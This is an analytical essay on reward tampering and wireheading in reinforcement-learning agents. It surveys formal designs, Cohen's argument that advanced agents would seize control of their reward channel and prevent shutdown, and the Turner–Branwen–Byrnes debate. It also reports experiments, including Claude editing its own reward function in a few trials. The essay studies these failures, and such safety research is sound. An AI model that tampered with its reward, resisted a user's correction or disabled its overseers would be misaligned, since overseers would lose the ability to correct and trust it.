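Exact Bayesian belief probably matters more. Because ρ covers every computable environment, the formal agent gives some probability to a box before it has ever used one, and can infer from indirect evidence that one exists. MuZero's network has no hypothesis about a box, and a low policy prior may keep the search from ever trying one. Even an exact Bayesian agent needs suitable starting beliefs to use the box. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, under which an agent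 is so convinced that leaving a certain policy will bring zero reward forever that it may never leave it, and so may never use the box if that policy doesn't.

The formal agents can also set the box to any program, without penalty, as part of an ordinary action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the original AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside. MuZero playing an Atari game fits that description well. It can only press the game's buttons, and unless the game has a bug, none of them rewrites the screen or the score.

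If such a bug existed, DreamerV3 would have to find it by luck. Its built-in randomness would probably trigger the bug within several thousand moves if that took a single Minecraft action. If it took five particular actions in a row, the randomness would guarantee only about a one in 10¹⁷ chance per attempt, and the agent would be unlikely ever to find the bug unless its policy already favored those actions for some other reason.

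## Formal agents that learn their reward function and can influence it

An agent has five steps left and receives a reward of 1 for each step of work. It can also use one step to alter the program that computes its reward, after which the program outputs a reward of 10 per step whatever the agent does. Working throughout yields 5, while altering the program first yields 4 × 10 = 40, so a planner that maximizes the reward it will receive alters the program.

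Another planner scores every imagined future with its current reward function. Under that function, the step spent altering the program earns 0 and each of the four remaining steps earns at most 1, so the alteration is worth at most 4 and the planner keeps working.

MuZero and Dreamer plan with a predictor trained on the rewards they have received, because they have no access to the reward function itself. Until the training data include an alteration of the program, the predictor has to extrapolate the reward that would follow one, and the planner does not alter the program as long as that predicted reward is below 1.25 a step. Once the data include an alteration, the predictor learns to output 10, and the planner alters the program because the predicted return is 40.

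### Scoring the future by the present reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues call the second planner's method current-reward-function optimization. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The two objectives differ in one index:

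reward received: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

present function: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here k is the current step, the sums run over later steps t, Sₜ is the state, and Θₜ is the reward program in force at step t.

Some changes to the program are desirable, because a user may need to correct it. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 per step for collecting rocks, five steps remain, and after one step the user will change it to reward collecting diamonds instead. The agent can use the first step to prevent the update. If it foresees that it will collect diamonds after the update, it expects a total reward of 1 under the current program if it allows the update and 4 if it doesn't, so it prevents the update. If it plans as though it would keep collecting rocks, it expects 5 if it allows the update and 4 if it doesn't, so it allows the update and then collects diamonds.

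The paper calls the agent that foresees the change TI-considering and the other TI-ignoring. TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that an agent's preferred plan changes from one step to the next. The paper compares several designs in a small grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial program rewards it for bringing rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent crosses the user's square. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

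| What the agent optimizes | Optimal behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Reward received | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Present function, TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
| The intended function, learned from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
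| The function the user would have set under a fixed safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent doesn't look for the user. It gets the correction because the direct way out of its corner crosses the user's square.

The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which draw actions, rewards and other variables as nodes and join them with arrows wherever one may affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions through that variable to a reward. For an agent that maximizes reward received, such a chain runs through the next reward program. For the TI-ignoring agent, every reward depends on the present program, which its actions come too late to change, so no chain runs through a later one. For the TI-considering agent, later programs still affect the reward through the agent's own later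 actions, which gives it a reason to preserve the program it has. (A diagram can only rule reasons out, since an arrow allows an effect without guaranteeing one.)

The TI-ignoring result assumes that the reward program is private and state-based. A private program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the program, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. With a state-based program, the reward for a future step depends on the state at that step, not on which program is running by then. The TI-considering agent needs a further assumption, that the program carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the program to learn something from the user's reaction.

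A learned reward predictor breaks the state-based assumption. MuZero's search resembles the TI-ignoring agent, since it scores all its simulated steps with the current network and ignores later training. But that network was trained on the rewards a program actually output, so if its latent state encodes that the program has changed, it predicts the changed reward. An agent could observe such a reward in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves.

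The better variant depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the program or about an agent that resists correction. The paper suggests that some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may be TI-considering, and that Q-learning, which values an action by the best possible next action, may be TI-ignoring.

Neither variant ensures that the initial reward function is good. If the program rewards collecting rocks and nobody corrects it, both agents collect rocks without tampering with anything. The paper leaves this problem open.

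Neither variant prevents tampering with the reward program's inputs, either. The paper's example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The present reward function would still give a high reward, because it reads the same false position. If the agent and the reward program share a sensor, faking its readings also deprives the agent of information it needs. If the reward program has its own sensor, the agent keeps that information and has more incentive to tamper.

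To address tampering with the reward function's inputs, the paper combines the TI-ignoring design with Hibbard's approach. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined agent has no reason to tamper with the program or its own world model, but the reward function must still read the agent's beliefs correctly.

### Treating reward as evidence

An agent could also treat each reward as a clue to what its designer wants. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call this value reinforcement learning. Their agent takes a single action, which leads to a state s. A judge who knows the true utility function u* sends u*(s) as the reward, and the agent's sensor may distort it on the way:

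r = d(u*(s))

An honest sensor leaves the reward unchanged. One that the agent has fixed at 1 shows 1 for every state.

The agent holds two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r in state s. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and it implies a probability for each reward:

C(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over all u with u(s) = r

When a reward arrives, the agent discards the utility functions that don't fit it and rescales the rest. The value of an action a is then

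V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions. Without further restrictions, this agent is the same as one that maximizes reward. Every utility function that survives the update gives u(s) = r, so the formula reduces to the expected reading of the sensor.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It believes with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and with probability 1/3 that losing is worth 1. If its reward sensor is accurate, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. If it loses and sets the sensor to always read 1, it in effect fabricates evidence that its designer wanted it to lose. The reading rules out the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, so the agent values losing at 1.

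The remedy is to allow only actions that keep the two sets of beliefs consistent. For every state that the action can lead to, and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In the losing position with the sensor fixed at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. Because these differ, the agent is not allowed to choose this action. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor.

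The main theorem states that under this restriction the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The formula no longer contains the reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The one-line proof uses Bayes' rule, which puts C(r | s) in the denominator of C(u | s, r). There it cancels B(r | s), and summing over rewards gives back the prior C(u). The agent still learns from the reward it sees, but no permitted action shifts its beliefs on average. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where you learn from seeing milk but not from deciding to look.

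In a toy version with five inner states, four kinds of sensor and ten candidate utility functions, the reward maximizer always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reading. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings all of those actions had honest sensors.

Over several steps, an agent that maximized the final formula directly, without the restriction, would have its present beliefs as its goal. It would then have a reason to avoid learning, like the TI-considering agent that keeps away from the user.

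The theorem covers one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences open. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the toy version, they worked out C from B using two states where they knew the sensor was accurate, which was enough for ten utility functions and seven possible rewards. For a large network, a designer would need many more such states and a suitable set of candidate functions. That set can cause trouble if it includes a function whose value is the sensor's reading, because every reading fits such a function.

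Some tampering also passes the test. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 is consistent, since both sets of beliefs predict 0. The paper extends this claim to the losing position, but that doesn't fit its own definition, because C gives a reward of 0 no probability there. If the two hypotheses about losing were equally likely, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would pass too. The agent gains nothing from either kind of tampering in a single step, but it might if it could later act on beliefs it had formed from the false reading.

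### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while they optimize it. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to get. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

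Formally, a learning process gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R

summed over histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point in the history onward. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so an even chance of the two careers gives half the banker function plus half the doctor function.

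A stronger property is uninfluenceability. The reward function then depends only on facts about the environment μ that the agent can discover but can't change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The child's beliefs about its parents determine which property holds. If it knows that they agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that they disagree and what each will say, the process is riggable. If each answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because banker and doctor are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But the child can influence it, since its choice of parent changes the answer whenever they disagree.

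A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that gives less reward under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions, a child who knows that she will say banker still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking the father gives more reward under both functions, 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to make such a choice. They also prove that every riggable process can be made to do so by relabelling the reward functions in a way that preserves their averages.

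Another theorem states that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. The proof relies on the freedom to choose which reward function belongs to which environment. In the example of the coin-flip parents, the world where both say banker can be assigned 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. The world where both say doctor gets the reverse, and the worlds where they disagree get half of each function. After the mother says banker, the two worlds that are still possible average to the banker function, as the original process requires.

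Unriggable processes can still lead to bad behaviour. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse which side its reward function favours without changing which side it plays. The reward function is equally likely to favour white or black either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward function, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

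Everitt and Hutter's restriction likewise keeps beliefs constant only on average, so it appears to have the same weakness once the agent can act on what it has learned. The equivalence theorem also implies that the reversal is optimal under some uninfluenceable process. Uninfluenceability therefore protects the designer only if the process links the world to the reward function as the designer intended.

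Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make a learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximize what that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

They tested this idea with Q-learning in a small grid. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money worth 10 to a banker lies directly above the agent, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies directly below, and each move carries a penalty of 0.1. The counterfactual agent learns the answer it would have heard if it had gone straight to the mother, and the study treats that answer as correct.

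| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its reward by the correct function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin flip | Asks the father and follows his advice | 2.45 | 5.0 |
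| They agree | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, it weights the two reward functions equally, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It can predict the answer, but the learning process counts only answers it has heard.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. The designers therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

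*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds two objections. An agent that can't affect what it will learn may still speed up the learning by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. The paper proposes making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that it doesn't resist when the user replaces that process.

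### Whether the reward refers to anything beyond itself

For the learning agents discussed so far, designers supplied some link between the evidence and the goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to work out this link from its observations. When people send a large reward to signal that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

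Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models fit all the agent's past data equally well. The reward equals the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera sees in the proximal model.

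The agent can separate the two by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal model. An agent that maximizes what the camera sees then has a reason to take lasting control of the camera, and of anyone who might interfere with it. Cohen's argument needs six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

- It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
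- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of information.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model.
- Experiments are cheap.
- It has a wide enough range of actions that gaining lasting control of its reward is probably possible.
- It can beat people who try to stop it, if beating them is possible.

A small calculation shows how the bias, the cost of experiments and the agent's horizon interact. Let the box normally show 0.5, and let the test cost one step of reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then collect 1 a step instead of 0.5. With n steps left, the test is worthwhile when the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 1/(n − 1). That is 1 in 4 with five steps left and 1 in 1,000 with 1,001 steps left. (The calculation ignores the risk that people intervene.)

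Cohen accepts that the argument fails when the agent has a short horizon or a narrow task. For a chess program, the idea that winning earns reward is far simpler than the idea that a computer on Earth is simulating a chess game and could be made to report a win, so a rational agent wouldn't spend time testing the second idea. The same is true for the games MuZero plays.

Among other objections, the interviewers suggest that designers could put paper in front of the camera themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that this adds only one clause to the proximal model, that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thinks it is worth investigating whether many such signals could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it.

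They also ask why the agent wouldn't just change its own code to report the maximum reward, which seems much easier than seizing power. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off, so an agent that maximizes long-term reward would also have to prevent that. For the same reason, he doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the predicted outcome as a competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people none for growing food.

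Cohen also doubts that having several AI systems watch each other would help. If the overseers also maximize reward, a more advanced agent can offer to secure everyone's reward permanently, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument depends on the offer being credible and all the overseers having the same flaw.

A more basic objection, associated with Alex Turner, is that training an agent with reward needn't make it want reward. Cohen answers that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some observation, such as the score in a new video game, as evidence about its goal. If the agent can interfere with that observation, the argument applies whether or not the observation is called reward. Cohen concedes that the argument fails for an agent with a large enough built-in bias towards the intended task.

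The data fit both models, so much depends on the bias, which has to come from the designer or the training process. Everitt, Hutter and their colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about agents that learn the intended reward function directly. Such an agent never observes that function, so it can't learn from data alone how the user's feedback relates to it. The designer has to specify the relation.

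The 2022 paper also discusses ways to avoid this outcome and concerns about each. The approaches include short horizons, imitation of people, risk aversion, and quantilization, which means choosing at random from the better actions of a trusted baseline instead of always taking the best one.

### Signals that agents can fill themselves

Most of these results describe optimal agents, and agents trained in practice can tamper when an optimal one wouldn't. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a satiation signal, a reward for relieving a need that they could also relieve without doing the task. The total return from this signal has a provable upper limit, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the study checked. In both tasks tested, PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, nevertheless produced agents that ended episodes with their needs relieved and the task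 unsolved. Agents did worse with the signal than without it.

A modest penalty for resetting the signal got the agents to do the task again. In theory, the limit on the return had already removed any gain from tampering, but only the penalty changed what the agents learned. The agents used PPO, which has no reward predictor, so the result doesn't show how a planner like MuZero would behave. Nine of the study's preregistered hypotheses also failed.

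*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues instead for architectures in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. Everitt, Hutter and their colleagues expect such barriers to fail against sufficiently capable agents, so they try to remove the incentive to gain control.

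## Whether planning on predicted reward makes reward the agent's goal

Removing an agent's incentive to control its reward matters only if the agent has that incentive. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that training usually creates it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replies that agents that plan, such as AlphaZero and MuZero, do optimize reward. Steven Byrnes, who compares AI designs with the brain, argues that whether an agent pursues reward depends on what its learned predictors track. The three have argued mostly in essays and comments on the online forum LessWrong, and the dispute has produced little data.

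### Turner: reward shapes the network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He expects deep reinforcement learning to produce few such agents, because reward changes the network during training so that the computations that led to it become more likely to recur.

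In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. If the robot later works out what the button does, pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again, and its training has not strengthened any tendency to seek that result.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by saying that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. In the corridor, training a policy to collect the reward of 2 also trains it to reach square 5, and the training data are consistent with either goal. He also argues that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so. He dismisses theorems that learning converges on the reward-maximizing policy because they assume an agent that tries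 everything, including actions that would destroy it.

The essay makes an exception for AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay's analysis to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. In later exchanges with Branwen, he wrote more precisely that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization power comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. AIXI meets that condition, but he denies that AlphaZero does, because its search relies on a learned evaluation of positions and its network plays very well without search.

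### Branwen: the search maximizes reward

Branwen thinks the exception covers the agents that matter, because capable agents will plan. His example is Go programs with tree search, which give up territory to make the win safer when they are ahead and take big risks when they are behind. They play this way because their search counts only wins and losses, not the margin. A program that had kept some habit from training, such as capturing stones, would not play like this. Given enough time, the search reaches the end of every line of play and no longer depends on the network's estimates. Branwen therefore regards the network as a cache of search results, whose errors further search and training will correct.

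The Go example shows that these programs pursue winning instead of territory. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because Turner lists winning among the things that merely accompany reward. A program whose goal is to win would play the same moves as one whose goal is to receive a reward of 1, because no move in Go produces that reward without a win.

The argument from unlimited search is also weaker for MuZero than for AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches with the true rules, so a longer search gets closer to the true result. MuZero searches with a learned model, so a longer search gets closer to the plan with the highest predicted return. Only new games bring the predictions closer to the reward signal. Without the trained prior, MuZero's search failed completely in two of the three games that He and colleagues tested.

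How much search contributes depends on when one measures it. MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which supports Turner. Hamrick and colleagues' results support both sides, because search helped mainly during training. MuZero's choice of move therefore depends mostly on the network, but much of the network's skill comes from training on earlier searches. "Most of the optimization power" has no agreed unit, and MuZero falls on different sides of Turner's distinction depending on whether training counts.

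Predicted reward may contribute little even inside the search. In an Atari game that gives reward at a steady rate, with MuZero's discount of 0.997, the first ten predicted rewards make up about 3% of the return, and the value network's estimate makes up the other 97%.

### A planner inside a model-free agent

In an answer on the LessWrong page *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Branwen also objects to limiting the claim to model-free methods, arguing that a model-free training method can produce a network that plans internally.

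Branwen's example is a choice between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull left. If training stops and someone swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. A second network is recurrent, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained by the same method on levers that swap from time to time. After a swap, it fails perhaps five times and then changes sides, although its weights stay fixed. It has learned to infer which lever gives a reward, and he says that reward is the optimization target of that learned procedure.

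The original MuZero would do badly on this test. Its network receives screens and past actions, and it learns about reward only through training. If training stops and the coin on square 5 no longer gives reward, the predictor still outputs 2 for the last step and the search still moves the token there. The frozen agent can replan when its position changes, but it can't detect a change in reward unless the screen shows it.

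In the same answer, Branwen concedes that a model-based method may learn something that doesn't optimize reward, and that the outcome depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation. This position is weaker than the claim that planners simply optimize reward.

Seth Herd, who has studied the neuroscience of decision-making, defends that stronger claim on the same page. He expects smart model-based agents to optimize reward more strictly than people do. People sacrifice themselves for others and mostly say they would refuse a machine that simulates a perfect life, but Herd attributes this to rough estimates of future reward, in which a vivid image such as a grieving family outweighs many small gains. He argues that a better planner would add up the rewards more accurately. However, this assumes that the planner is estimating the reward signal itself. If the predictor assigns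 reward to something else, adding it up more accurately won't make the agent pursue the signal.

### Byrnes: a planner and an editor of its desires

Byrnes starts from that question in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay that predates Turner's. He considers agents that learn to predict both immediate reward and longer-term value, such as MuZero. Such an agent learns what leads to reward only by acting and receiving it.

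He splits the agent into a planner that starts with no desires and an updating process, which he calls a demon, that edits the planner's desires. This process compares how much the planner desired an outcome with the reward that arrived. If the planner gave an outcome 10 points and the reward was −5, the process makes that outcome less desirable. The process doesn't understand the world, so it follows a rule of thumb, such as adjusting whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

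In MuZero, the desires correspond to the reward predictor and the value function, and the demon corresponds to training. The planner and demon together can be called a reward maximizer, while the planner alone pursues whatever its predictors rate highly. Byrnes criticizes experts who write as if agents plan to maximize future reward, citing the paper by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues on learning a reward function online as an example. Turner quotes this remark with approval but thinks many experts really believe that agents plan this way, as he did during his PhD on reinforcement learning.

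Byrnes doesn't conclude that planners never pursue the signal. A planner that knows it receives reward can come to desire reward as it can desire anything else in its world model. He distinguishes two versions:

- A weak wireheading drive means that the agent wants more reward, other things equal.
- A strong wireheading drive means that it cares about nothing else.

He thinks nearly all people have something like the weak drive. He also thinks the rule of thumb would usually produce it in machines, because food, friends and other things get credit alongside the signal.

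Byrnes gives three reasons why even the weak drive may not appear. The first is that if credit goes mostly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much of it. This fits MuZero, whose predictor uses only the state and action that precede the reward. It fits Dreamer less well, because its predictor uses the latent state after the action, which may already contain the result if the screen shows the score.

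He calls the second reason "Finders Keepers". The updating process acts only when a prediction is wrong. A child learns that sweets predict a pleasant reward, and much later learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. By then the child already predicts the reward accurately, so there is no error left to assign to the brain signals, and they don't become desirable. Psychologists call this blocking.

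The third is a possible bias towards simple functions of sensory input over abstract knowledge. Byrnes is unsure how this bias works, and it could make reward either more or less likely to become the goal of a machine whose reward channel is easy to observe.

### An agent that represents its reward channel

Consider a MuZero-like agent in the corridor with the switch that makes the scoring device report 2 on every move. The agent has trained without using the switch. At some point its latent state comes to include a feature that is 1 whenever the device is about to report a reward, whatever the cause. (MuZero has little reason to form this feature, because the coin already predicts everything in its data. Dreamer might form it sooner if the device is visible, since it has to reconstruct the picture.)

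Suppose that the reward predictor simply adds up two numbers, w₁ when the token reaches the far coin and w₂ when the device is about to report a reward. After each move, training changes the number for every feature that was present:

w ← w + η(r − r̂)

Reaching the coin turns on both features, while pulling the switch turns on only the second. The predictor's output for the switch therefore depends on how well it had learned the coin's reward before the second feature appeared. Training splits any remaining error equally between the two numbers. As before, the coin is worth 1.8 from square 3, and the switch is worth ten times its predicted reward per move.

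| Coin reward already predicted (of 2) | Predicted reward per move, switch | Predicted return, switch | Better plan in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Switch |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | Switch |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 1 | Far coin |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Far coin |

The last row shows Finders Keepers in its pure form. The protection holds if the predictor has learned at least 82% of the coin's reward before the new feature appears. A real network shares its weights among features in ways this sum ignores, so the exact percentage means little, but the order probably matters there too.

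In the second row the agent has only a weak wireheading drive, since w₁ ends at 1.5 and w₂ at 0.5. The planner still prefers the switch, because the switch gives reward on every move and the coin gives it only once. Byrnes hopes that conservative design can contain a weak drive, because the agent also cares about other things. This seems less likely to work when the agent can collect the signal without limit.

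In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner withdraws his argument that an agent would learn other goals before it knew about reward, because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. That training could then strengthen a tendency to seek reward. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

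The agent may not pull the switch even if its predicted return is high, because a low policy prior may keep the search from ever trying it. At this stage Turner and Branwen can agree on everything the agent does and still describe it differently. Branwen counts the agent as optimizing reward because it walks to the coin by comparing predicted returns, while Turner does not because it has shown no preference for the reward signal over the coin.

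Their expectations differ once the agent pulls the switch by accident. In the last row, the predictor predicted 0 and the device reports 2, so with η = 0.1 a single move raises w₂ to 0.2. The predicted return is now 2 for the switch and 1.8 for the coin. Later searches that try the switch will favour it, the policy network will learn from those searches, and the new games will confirm the prediction. For an agent that keeps exploring and training, Branwen's expectation looks right.

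Turner has two answers to accidents of this kind. One is to keep the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing it would do. The other is that an agent that cares about rubbish will then refuse to press it, because it foresees that pressing would change what it cares about. Byrnes expects a self-aware planner to go further and sabotage the process that edits its desires, unless it has come to like that process. Both refusal and sabotage require a planner that can represent its own updates. MuZero's search ignores its later training, so only the order of learning and the policy prior keep it from pressing the button.

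It is still unclear whether the agent counts as a reward optimizer after the accident. It now always takes the reward without doing the task, which seems to meet Turner's 2022 definition. In the later essay, Turner sets a stricter test. After standard training, the agent must choose the signal over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, by trying to influence the signal itself. An agent that has learned about one switch might fail that test with a different scoring device.

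On Byrnes's account, whether planning on predicted reward makes reward the agent's goal depends on how the predictor generalizes. If the predictor attributed reward to the device's report, it would rate a new way of producing reports highly, but if it attributed reward to the particular switch, it would have to learn the value of each new device from experience. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* similarly notes that an agent that judges plans by its current values could still give a high value to a future in which it has tampered with the machine that dispenses reward.

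### What experiments have tested

A brief search found no experiment that let a MuZero or Dreamer agent alter its own reward, though one may exist. In late 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited.

The closest set-up for a planning agent is in *AIXIjs*. One of its grid worlds contains a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors, so that it perceives every later reward as the largest whole number JavaScript can handle safely, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than anything else in the grid gives. But these agents plan with Bayesian beliefs over a set of possible worlds and have no neural reward predictor, so the demonstration can't test the effect of the order of learning or the protection that a trained policy prior provides.

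In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, PPO agents, which have no model, had to find a key and open a door. Some of them could also take an action that reset their satiation signal. Agents with that action solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it on the same random seeds. In a second puzzle, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The study had predicted 6 successes with the action.

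PPO is one of the model-free methods that Turner's essay addresses, so these results show that the essay's argument doesn't hold for an agent that can reach the button throughout training. The essay allows for this, since it advises keeping the button out of reach early in training. The results don't show whether the agents would have looked for a new way to reset the signal, which would distinguish a reward optimizer from an agent that has only learned a bad habit.

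Turner supports his view with an Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead the language model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He admits that the study tests only tampering, and that the same behaviour can come from different motives. A language model choosing its next words is also a poor stand-in for an agent that searches over predicted rewards.

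An experiment on MuZero could avoid much of the difficulty about motives, because researchers can inspect the agent's predictions. They could train it with the switch out of reach, then make the switch available and record the reward predictor's output for it before the first pull. After the agent had learned to use the switch, they could repeat the test with a second, unfamiliar device. An output near 0 for the new device would mean the predictor had learned about only the first switch, and an output near 2 would mean it had learned to track the signal.

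## Salt-deprived rats: reward computed in the brain and reward predicted by a network

An agent that predicts reward might seem more like an animal than one that only stores values, since it looks ahead and evaluates future outcomes. An experiment on salt-deprived rats tests this resemblance. The rats responded correctly to a reward they had never received, the first time it mattered.

### A lever that announced salt

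Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rat did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

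After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state none of the rats had ever been in. The next day the levers came out again, at first without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

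Later that day, salt did follow the lever. The rats showed about 40 times as many signs of liking the taste as before (tongue movements and paw licking, as with sugar), but the lever did not become more attractive. Five days later, after free access to salt had restored their salt balance, they had partly gone back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

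Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be worth nibbling, but that wouldn't explain why the rats kept ignoring the third lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments with similar results, in which rats learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt. When the rats later became short of salt, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid on its own, even if they had never tasted salt while short of it.

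### Predicting the taste and judging it

A stored average of past rewards can't produce this behaviour. The salt lever had always led to something disgusting, so its stored value was negative, and nothing had happened since to raise it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have predicted the salty taste itself, and not just how bad it had been. This also explains why only the salt lever became more appealing. The rats then had to judge the predicted taste by what their bodies needed at that moment.

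Dayan and Berridge make the value function depend on a bodily state m as well as on the situation s:

V(s₀, m) = E[r(s₀, m) + γr(s₁, m) + γ²r(s₂, m) + …]

Temporal-difference learning stores V for the bodily state m in which the learning took place, and doesn't specify how V should change when m changes. A planner can recompute V if it knows which situations will follow and has the function r for the new m. The rats could learn from experience that salt follows the lever, but not what salt is worth to a rat that is short of it.

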